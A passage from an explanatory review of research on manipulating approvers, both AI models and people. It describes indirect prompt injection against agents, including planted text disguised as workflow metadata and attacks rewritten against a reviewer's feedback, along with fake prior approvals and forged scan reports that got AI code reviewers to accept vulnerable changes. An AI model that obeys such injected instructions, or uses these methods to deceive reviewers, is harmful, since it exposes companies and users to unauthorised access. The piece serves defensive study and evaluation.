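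Researchers in this field use "prompt injection" loosely. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-promotion that contains no command, so its results concern persuasion. Success rates from *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) and from Mu and colleagues aren't directly comparable because the two studies define success differently. *ResumeShield* counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes, whereas Mu and colleagues count any move up a class, including one from potential to strong match that might not affect who gets an interview.

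Comparable experiments on grant applications and expense claims are hard to find. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) identifies applicants' submissions as a natural route for indirect injection. It proposes a system that cleans the text and scores any injection attempt as part of the evaluation, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack would work.

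### Checks, people and attackers who adapt

These experiments isolate the effect of a command well because they hold the rest of the submission constant and give the model little besides a document. But if a company's software refuses any request that lacks the manager's recorded approval, an approver's attack success rate in an experiment would greatly overstate the company's risk. A person who reviews the request after the model could also stop it, though the faulty explanations in the résumé tests suggest that this person should see more than the model's reasons.

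Tests with a fixed command understate the risk, because a real attacker can revise the command. Zhou and colleagues let a model rewrite the hidden text up to three times in response to the review it had produced. Average ratings reached 9.84 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.00 with DeepSeek-Chat, but only 6.99 with GPT-5. These averages somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers kept the highest rating from each series of attempts. Rewriting also helped against a reviewer that looked for commands before scoring. DeepSeek-Chat detected 99 of 100 ordinary attacks but only 24 of 100 that a model had written to avoid detection.

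However, an attacker may not get to see the approver's responses. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, August 2026) studied an attacker who can practise beforehand but gets only one attempt at each real target. The targets were AI agents doing legal, financial, security and software operations work. The attack system learned general strategies from 480 practice cases, in which it could see the target model's reasoning, and then wrote one text for each of 60 new cases. The agents' instructions warned of malicious content, and every test included one of two further defences in the prompt. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two defences.

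| Target model | Fixed command | Text prepared through practice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.7 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 26.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 49.2 |

An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a planted action, which the researchers confirmed from the record of what it did, rather than if it approved something it should have rejected. With 60 cases and one run for each defence, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, GPT-5.4 mini carried out about half of the planted actions despite the warnings, so its good results against a stock command in the paper reviews don't guarantee that it would resist a better-prepared attacker.

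One example involves workflow metadata, the status and routing information attached to a request. An agent reviewing an invoice labelled a fixed command to make an update as an injection and ignored it. When the planted text looked like routing metadata, which was a normal part of the task, the agent made the same update and went on to complete the review. The study does not report a separate success rate for invoice reviews.

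### Success rates since 2025

The paper reviews by Li and colleagues remain the best evidence on how rates have changed, because they apply the same command and measure to successive models. They show a large improvement for one company's models and none for another's. Broader tests of AI agents also suggest that rates depend on the developer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of undefended attacks succeeded according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a set of fixed rules. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 33.8% against the much older GPT-4o mini, and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

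Haiku's low rate came with a drop in its score on the user's actual task, from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present. An attacker who can't control an approver may still be able to disrupt it. In Microsoft's AI approvals, a failed analysis moves the request to the next stage by default, so disruption could even help the attacker.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November test of models that write compliance documents, shows a wider spread in success rates across models. Attacks altered the document as intended 89.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. These models differ in size as well as age, and Qwen2.5-7B is very small. Sonnet 5 never followed a direct override, and three other kinds of attack each succeeded against it at most 5% of the time, so at least one remaining kind must have succeeded considerably more often than 10.7% of the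 time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest of these tests, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability, which fits the contrast between OpenAI and Google in the paper reviews. The rates are lower than in the other tests, but to succeed, an attack had to both cause a harmful action and meet rules about concealing it. The competition also tested models at only one point in time, so its low rates don't show that models have improved since 2025.

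A success rate per attempt can understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance of success would become 39% after 100 attempts, and an 8.5% chance would become 59% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that has failed once will often fail again, but the attacker can also learn from each failure. A company can limit how often the contractor resubmits a request, but the contractor can still practise on other models. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time.

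## Experiments with persuasive descriptions and false claims

Experiments on false claims and persuasive descriptions are easiest to interpret when the right answer doesn't depend on what the requester writes, because any change in the verdict is then an error. Checking code for security flaws nearly meets this condition, so most of the experiments use it.

### How automated code review works

Programmers who share a project usually propose changes through a pull request, which contains the line-by-line change, a title, a description and commit messages, which are short notes saved with each step of the work. The reviewer has to judge the change, and the contributor uses the accompanying text to argue for it. Contributors can also make their case in code comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program but a model reads.

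When someone opens a pull request, an automated reviewer receives the change and the contributor's text, and it can often search the project's files and history. It then posts comments and recommends accepting or rejecting the change. A person may make the final decision, or the project may merge whatever the reviewer approves. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI took part in reviewing one in seven pull requests by late 2025.

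Descriptions are useful because code often doesn't show why somebody wrote it. For example, a strange-looking line may work around a fault in another company's product. But a description doesn't affect whether the code has a security flaw.

### Telling a model that the code is safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues first tested whether a bare assertion could change a model's verdict. They collected 247 files with a known flaw and 250 files in which programmers had fixed one, all from real projects, and asked six models whether each file was vulnerable. Every model judged every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. The prompts differed only in what they said about the code. One was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it didn't.

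The table shows the percentage of files that each model called vulnerable under the neutral prompt and under the prompt that firmly denied the flaw.

| Model | Flawed files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Flawed files, flaw denied | Fixed files, flaw denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
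| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 75.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 71.2 |

The denial cut GPT-4o mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the individual rates are mostly of historical interest.

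The columns for fixed files are more informative. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini called nearly every file vulnerable, including the fixed ones, and with the denial it called nearly every file safe. It could hardly tell flawed files from fixed ones in either case, so the denial made it less likely to raise an alarm but took away little ability to find flaws. Opus 4.5 separated the two groups better after the denial, because its alarms about fixed files fell more than its alarms about flawed ones.

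These rates warrant some caution. Alexopoulos and colleagues manually examined 240 alarms about fixed files and found that a quarter identified real but unrelated flaws. The models also often called a flawed file vulnerable for the wrong reason. With the neutral prompt, this was true of 46.0% of Opus 4.5's detections and 71.0% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

A larger limitation is that the denial appeared in the operator's prompt. Contributors can't write there, and a model has some reason to believe what it reads there.

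### Resubmitting known flaws

The second experiment therefore used only text that a contributor controls. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 documented vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had fixed, undid each fix, and submitted the result as a new pull request in a private copy of the project. The reviewer was the tool that the project itself used, which was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 17 vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit, a specialised review service, for the other 16. These tools ran on models including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The setting favoured the reviewer, because a project's history contains the original fix and sometimes a warning about the flaw.

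When the description only named the changed files, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. A bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four acceptances. The fourth involved a flaw that affects only a configuration its developers advise against.

Next, the researchers added stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code or that the change was correct. They tried every combination of three such claims on each vulnerability, 264 tests in all. Claude Code accepted only one of the 29 changes it had rejected earlier, and it rejected that one again in all five repeat reviews. Some claims backfired. Claude Code had accepted one change with the plain description but rejected it when the description said the change added a protection that the code removed. In another review, it wrote that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in comments.

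The successful attack used a language model to argue for each change in detail, with reasons based on the code instead of appeals to authority. With the first version of the text, 15 of the 33 changes passed. After each rejection, the model revised the text to answer the reviewer's objections, up to ten times. By the end, 32 changes had passed, at a cost of less than $2 per round. The change that failed contained a function call that runs arbitrary text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged it every time.

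Four of the 32 had also passed with the plain description, so the attack reversed 28 of 29 rejections. In repeat reviews, Claude Code accepted the final versions 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one approval.

One of the accepted changes removed a permission check from Strapi, a system for managing website content. The change's description included a formal proof that it couldn't expose forbidden data. The proof assumed that the program would still enforce users' permissions, which the removed check had been there to ensure. The reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security.

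Most of the attack's success evidently came from the feedback rather than from repeated attempts. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected changes ten times each with the plain description, Claude Code accepted 4% of the attempts and CodeRabbit 8%. They also generated ten new descriptions for each of the 17 changes that had passed only after revision, this time without letting the attacking model see any reviews. At least one description passed for 7 of the 17 changes, but none passed all five repeat reviews.

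Feedback is easy to get in open source, where anyone can copy a project together with its review instructions. The contractor who wants the customer database probably has no copy of the company's approver, but will get much the same information if the company sends requesters the model's reasons for a rejection.

### Removing the contributor's text

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested redaction, the removal of requester-written text before the approver sees the request. With the description emptied, the approver rejected 16 of the 32 changes that had passed. With the commit message and code comments also removed, it rejected another 12. The four that still passed were the same four that had passed with the plain description, so full redaction removed the attack's entire effect.

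Partial redaction worked less well with CodeRabbit. Without the description, it still accepted 11 of its 16 changes, compared with 5 of 17 for Claude Code. Leaving either the commit message or the comments in place let one more hostile change through.

All of these changes were hostile, so it is unknown how much redaction would harm honest contributors. Code review also suits redaction unusually well, because the reviewer can still inspect the change itself. If an access request's justification were redacted, the approver would have no explanation of why the contractor needs the database.

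### Claims that a reviewer can and can't check

*SEVRA-BENCH*, a test from June 2026, compares many kinds of misleading description. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) undid the fixes for 150 known vulnerabilities and had language models write 15 kinds of description for each, producing 2,250 hostile pull requests. The eight models tested could read the change and search the project before approving or rejecting the pull request. Their instructions asked for a code review but did not mention security.

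Melo and colleagues then removed the easy cases by having two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, review all 2,250 pull requests and keeping only the 1,062 that at least one approved. This makes the test more demanding and cheaper to run, but a model's rejection rate on the remaining cases probably understates its rate on the full set. For example, a model that approved 30% of the 1,062 but would have rejected all the dropped cases would have approved only 14% of the full set. The selection especially biases the results against Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, which are also among the eight models tested, because each remaining case was one that at least one of them had approved.

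Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, all of which now have successors, rejected roughly 70% or more of the remaining changes under every kind of description. The other five models (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) did much worse overall, and their results depended heavily on the description.

| What the description does | Rejection rates among the five weaker models |
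|---|---|
| Says the team has already approved the change | Below 35% |
| Says another program requires the change | Below 35% |
| Says the change fixes a bug | Below 40% |
| Says customers are suffering while they wait | 10% for Grok Code Fast, 80% for DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| Uses dense jargon that discourages questions | 30–40% for Grok Code Fast and Kimi K2.5 |
| Hides the change in a long list of harmless ones | 15% for Grok Code Fast |
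| Says the change improves security | About half or more |

The most effective descriptions made claims that the reviewer could not check, such as an invented earlier approval. Descriptions that conflicted with the change itself did worse. When a description mentioned new tests that the change did not contain, GPT-5.4 nano often detected the mismatch and rejected the change. It was more likely to approve a change when the description cited a fictitious review.

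The contractor's equivalent is to falsely tell an approver that the project manager has agreed, when the approver's workflow doesn't include checking the manager's decision.

The differences between rows are only approximate, because the selection left a different mix of flaws under each kind of description, and some flaws are harder to find than others. Comparing identical code avoids this problem. Of the changes that GLM-5 let through because of a supposed earlier approval, it rejected more than 80% when they came with other descriptions. That high rate is partly expected, since GLM-5 rejected most changes anyway.

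The strongest models resisted manipulation in different ways. Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, yet it was among the most robust reviewers, apparently because it investigated the project more thoroughly. A model can resist manipulation without recognising it, provided that it checks the claims. The models also didn't always recognise the security problem. For one type of memory error, Opus 4.7 scored only 30% and GPT-5.5 20% on a measure that counts a rejection only if it cites the security issue. Often the reviewer had identified the programming mistake, which is enough to stop the change, but hadn't explained how an attacker could exploit it.

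*SEVRA-BENCH* contains no honest pull requests, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Each attack was also a single attempt. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did well, but given how much revision helped against Claude Code and CodeRabbit, they might do worse against an attacker who kept trying.

### False reports from analysis tools

A claim may be more convincing if it seems to come from software. Many teams use a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it, and pass its findings to a model. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) examined what happens when such findings are false. Liu and Gao gave models short pieces of code, some with a known flaw and some with the flaw fixed, along with notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.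 A model could refute every false note by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes but 64% with false assurances. False warnings about fixed code raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

Some models call almost everything vulnerable, so a false warning can't push them much further. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

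- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), measured on flawed code
- Warning shift = P(vulnerable | false warning) − P(vulnerable | true notes), measured on fixed code

If the notes only changed a model's general willingness to raise an alarm, false assurances and false warnings should shift its verdicts by about the same amount. Liu and Gao found that assurances caused a larger shift in four model configurations, predicted in writing that the same would hold for other models, and tested seven new ones. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", and false warnings moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The difference between the two shifts was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. The largest drop in detection was 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Neither kind of note had much effect on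 Kimi K2.6, which called most code vulnerable regardless.

Models seem to accept assurances mainly because they don't check them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao turned this into a defence. One model call checks the notes against the code, and the reviewing model is then shown which notes the code contradicts. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to chance. In an early test, rewording the assurances as claims to verify had produced a gain of 18 points, but on new code the gain shrank to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant,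 so a single good result for a reworded prompt may not hold up.

A dishonest requester will nearly always write assurances, so the asymmetry favours the attacker. However, these false notes arrived through the operator's own channel, as output from a tool the model had reason to trust. A forged scan result in the contractor's justification would be equally convincing only if the model mistook it for a real one. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. In a simulated review workflow, forged commit details and a forged earlier scan report suppressed up to 97% of the detections that a model had made without them. Instructions to ignore such context did not stop the attack.

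### Persuasion without evidence

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive sentences that give a grader little or no evidence about the work itself, and that an ideal grader would therefore ignore. They added these sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems and had 14 models grade the solutions from 0 to 5. The sentences used seven techniques: saying that the grader had accepted similar work before, citing majority opinion, citing an expert, flattering the grader, asking for effort to be rewarded, asking for pity, and appealing to the grader's identity as a logical and accurate judge.

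The effects were small. In the detailed results, which cover four of the models, the largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average grade on a set of competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's grades often fell, and citing majority opinion lowered them on all six sets of problems, by up to 6.5%. Referring to earlier grading was the strongest technique, raising grades by an average of 3.55%, but Hwang and colleagues calculated this average only from the cases where the grade rose. Combining two techniques had more effect, raising one model's grades by up to 10.6%.

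A rise of a tenth of a point matters only if it moves a solution past some threshold, which the study didn't test. The graders were already lenient, giving these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4, and all are now old models. Telling one model to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because it used the persuasive sentence in its reasoning.

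### Why some experiments find no effect

Thornton (2026) found no reliable effect of misleading comments in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and asked eight models to review them, with and without comments making claims such as that a security team had approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%, and the weakest model improved from 53% to 58%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. In a subset of 30 programs, more elaborate comments with invented review records or references to real security standards were no more effective at misleading the models.

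This contradicts the success of Alexopoulos and colleagues less than it seems to, because their stock claims also failed. Their successful attacks used arguments written for a particular piece of code and revised after each failure. Thornton's comments were fixed in advance, and Thornton acknowledges that the paper doesn't cover attackers who revise their comments. In *ALIBI* (2026), comments tailored to the code and adapted to the reviewer did suppress correct reports of flaws.

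The type of code probably matters as well, because a comment has less room to mislead when the flaw is plainly visible in one line. Most of Thornton's programs were between 15 and 60 lines long, and ordinary analysis tools could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues kept the code constant while varying its author's reputation, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier check. These cues generally had 1.3 to 2 times as much effect when a model could find the flaw only by reasoning about the program's behaviour as when the flaw had a recognisable pattern.

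Thornton's scoring may have hidden some effects. A flaw counted as found if the model's answer contained one of several keywords, and every program had a flaw, so false alarms would have gone unnoticed. A model that raised an alarm about everything would have scored perfectly with or without comments, and most of the models in the table above came close to a perfect score under the neutral prompt. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. Thornton calculated that the test would almost certainly have detected a ten-point drop, but that a five-point drop would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

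Shahriar and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that either a distinguished security engineer or a new junior developer had written the code. Its overall detection rate barely differed, yet 27 individual verdicts changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. The researchers interpret this as two opposite effects cancelling out, although ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. GPT-5.2 found more flaws when the supposed author was the distinguished engineer, so a claim of expertise may even make some models more careful. The wording of the task changed both models' detection rates on C and C++ code by between 11 and 22 percentage points, but the operator writes that part of the prompt, rather than the person submitting the code.

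The number of comments may also matter. *Adversarial deception*, a study by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found that reassuring comments worked best when they made up a tiny fraction of a file, and that very large numbers could make a model more suspicious. The effect also varied between models, so a test that uses only one amount of text may miss it.

Thornton advises against removing comments before review, which seems to conflict with the good results of redaction. The main evidence is that DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when Thornton removed the misleading comments. But its rate was also 89% on programs that had never had comments, and the difference between that rate and 93% wasn't statistically significant. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better after the removal. Thornton's preferred defence, giving the model an analyser's findings to verify,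 reached a detection rate of 96.9%. The test favoured this defence, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that analysers could detect every flaw, and the findings contained no false assurances of the kind that misled Liu and Gao's models.

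## Experiments with human approvers

Many companies have a person review requests before or after a model does, so it matters whether people handle weak or dishonest justifications better than models do. Researchers began studying this long before language models existed, first asking whether a stated reason makes people say yes even when it explains nothing.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

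The best-known test is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty reason (having to make copies) and others a real one (being in a rush). A request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

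| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

With small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were granting favours out of habit whenever the request came with something phrased like a reason. With large requests, the empty reason made no difference. The real reason seemed to help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

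Popular accounts tend to leave out the second row and treat the first as a general rule about people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found the figures too noisy to support much. The rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. When Gelman pooled small and large requests, agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason's advantage over no reason was 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that empty reasons work only for small requests is also weak, because the effects for small and large requests differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19.

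Attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found that people at copying machines were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so the content of the reason mattered. Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, although the conditions weren't identical. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of agreement but argued that agreeing to a request is a poor measure of whether somebody thought about it.

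In the more recent *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (2018), Heino, Knittle and colleagues texted 280 young people daily reminders to wear a motion sensor, some with a reason and some without. Giving a reason made no reliable difference to how long they wore it, according to a summary by the behavioural-science firm Irrational Labs. However, a reminder isn't quite a request for approval, and the participants had already agreed to take part.

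In a less famous experiment, Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only an instruction to return it to a nonexistent room. Ten received it as an unsigned request, the usual form for memos in that workplace, and nine sent it back. Of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form, 18 did. The samples are tiny, and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Still, the result parallels a test by Hou and colleagues, in which an AI agent ignored an obvious planted command but carried out a less obvious one disguised as workflow metadata. The secretaries had less to lose, since returning the memo gave nobody access to anything.

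If the distinction between small and large requests is real, approvals may count as small requests, for which an empty reason can be enough. Langer and colleagues defined a request's size by how much trouble it caused the person who agreed. Granting the contractor access to the customer database could be disastrous for the company, but the approver only has to click a button.

### Reasons in phone permission requests

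When a phone app requests access to the user's location or contacts, the phone shows a prompt to allow or refuse, and the developer can add a sentence of explanation. The user is the approver, and the developer's sentence is the justification.

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, tested such explanations in an online experiment with 772 smartphone users. Lecture slides by Xu, in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, give the main result for 568 participants, who approved 74% of requests with an explanation and 66% without one. The researchers also wrote 14 explanations for a request from an invented party-planning app, and approval didn't differ significantly between them. As in the copying machine experiment, the presence of a reason seems to have mattered more than its content. However,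 772 people divided among 14 wordings is only about 55 per wording, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, also found that explanations raised approval. In their experiment, 473 people made about 1,800 decisions while using mock-up apps. Explanations had a stronger effect when the request appeared as soon as the app opened than when it appeared as the app needed the data. Every explanation followed the same design, saying how and why the app needed the permission, so the experiment couldn't compare informative explanations with empty ones. Among real apps, Elbitar and colleagues found explanations for only 16% of 2,569 permission requests, and only about half of those explanations added anything to the phone's own message. Content may still matter, since CISPA, the German research centre behind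 this work, says that naming the function that needs the permission helps make an explanation clear and persuasive.

The largest of these experiments, *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, both at Google, 2026), showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. Each request came with no reason, an informative reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or a bare statement that the app needed the location to function. Neither the presence of a reason nor its content had a detectable effect on decisions. The type of app had a large effect, with 42.9% of participants refusing the wallpaper app, 16.9% the news app and 2.4% the ride-hailing app.

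Many participants evidently paid little attention to the reasons. When Berke and Johnson asked which reason the ride-hailing app had just given, only 32% answered correctly. But the reasons had no detectable effect on the decisions of that 32% either, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Participants may have judged the request by what they already knew about such apps.

It's hard to say why this result differs from the earlier ones. Tan and colleagues' participants saw requests both with and without an explanation, which may have drawn their attention to it. By 2026, phone users had also had 12 more years to learn to ignore the details in permission requests. None of the three experiments put the participants' own data at risk.

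If users ignore the reason, a dishonest developer gains nothing by inventing a good one. But an honest admission doesn't deter users either. Most participants gave the wallpaper app their location, and mentioning advertising didn't measurably change that. An AI approver receives the whole justification every time unless software removes it, so it has more chances both to notice an admission and to be deceived by a lie. *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027), a fuller account of the Google research, also reports a survey of 323 app developers. Most supported making reasons compulsory, but some worried that apps would give dishonest reasons and asked how the platform would verify them.

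### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as they accumulate. Programmers who use AI coding agents are especially exposed to it, because an agent may ask permission for dozens or hundreds of commands a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

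Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A rule that required approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. This figure assumes the testers would have behaved the same way with a model checking alongside them. They might have relaxed further, or paid more attention if the model had passed them only the few doubtful cases.

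Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful to begin with. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

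Data from ordinary use support this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate would be unremarkable on its own, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to examine plans more carefully, although they can also reject a safe plan for being clumsy. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some kinds of command automatically.

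Anthropic has an interest in these results, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default in its product. The setting was also artificial. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

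The experiment's main limitation as a study of manipulation is that it didn't test the effect of a persuasive justification. The command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it carefully, so the experiment measured whether approvers were paying attention. A false but persuasive justification is a different problem, because an approver can read every word of the request and still believe it. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on.

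### Giving the approver more information

People can also approve a bad request because the approval screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

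Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 such requests, half of them malicious. They divided the volunteers equally among four displays. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the researchers' own design, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's rule.

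| Display | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the new display's advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment for task differences, the new display reduced improper approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that involved a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each display.

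The extra facts came from a trusted recorder that logged the agent's actions, not the agent's own account of them. Because these facts were much like verified attributes, the result supports giving human approvers more verified attributes. It doesn't show that more text from the requester would help. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people might trust a wrong summary, but they haven't yet tested this.

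The increase in refusals of honest requests looks small in the table but could be large in practice, because when attacks are rare, even slightly more suspicion affects almost only honest people. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests is malicious, as in the invented figures for the customer database. Out of 100,000 requests, approvers who saw the new display instead of the short description would stop about 31 more malicious ones and refuse about 5,800 more honest ones. The second number is very rough because it comes from a difference of seven decisions out of 120.

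People probably also look less carefully when malicious requests are rare. With the most basic display, these volunteers refused 45% of malicious requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the volunteers only had to judge requests, and half of the requests were malicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger in workplaces where violations are rare.

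### People and models on the same permission requests

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025), a study from ETH Zurich with co-authors at Huawei, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users in the UK and the US. Each of the 111 tasks described a popular app requesting access to something such as the camera, contacts or location, sometimes with a scenario that explained what the user was doing at the time. Six models, all now old, then decided the same tasks.

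The models agreed with the majority of users on between 75% of tasks (DeepSeek-V3) and 86% (GPT-4.1). The majority can be wrong, and users often disagreed with each other. GPT-4o matched individual users' decisions only 66% of the time, or 70% when it was given a short statement of the user's preferences.

The answer was clearer in six of the scenarios, where the app had no good reason to request access. Participants refused these requests only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. Six scenarios are too few to rank the models, but the better ones were evidently stricter than the average user. Groschupp and colleagues note that some models granted access when a justification sounded plausible, for example that a booking app is a location-based service and so needs the user's location. A model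 can come up with that argument itself, so a developer might not have to supply it.

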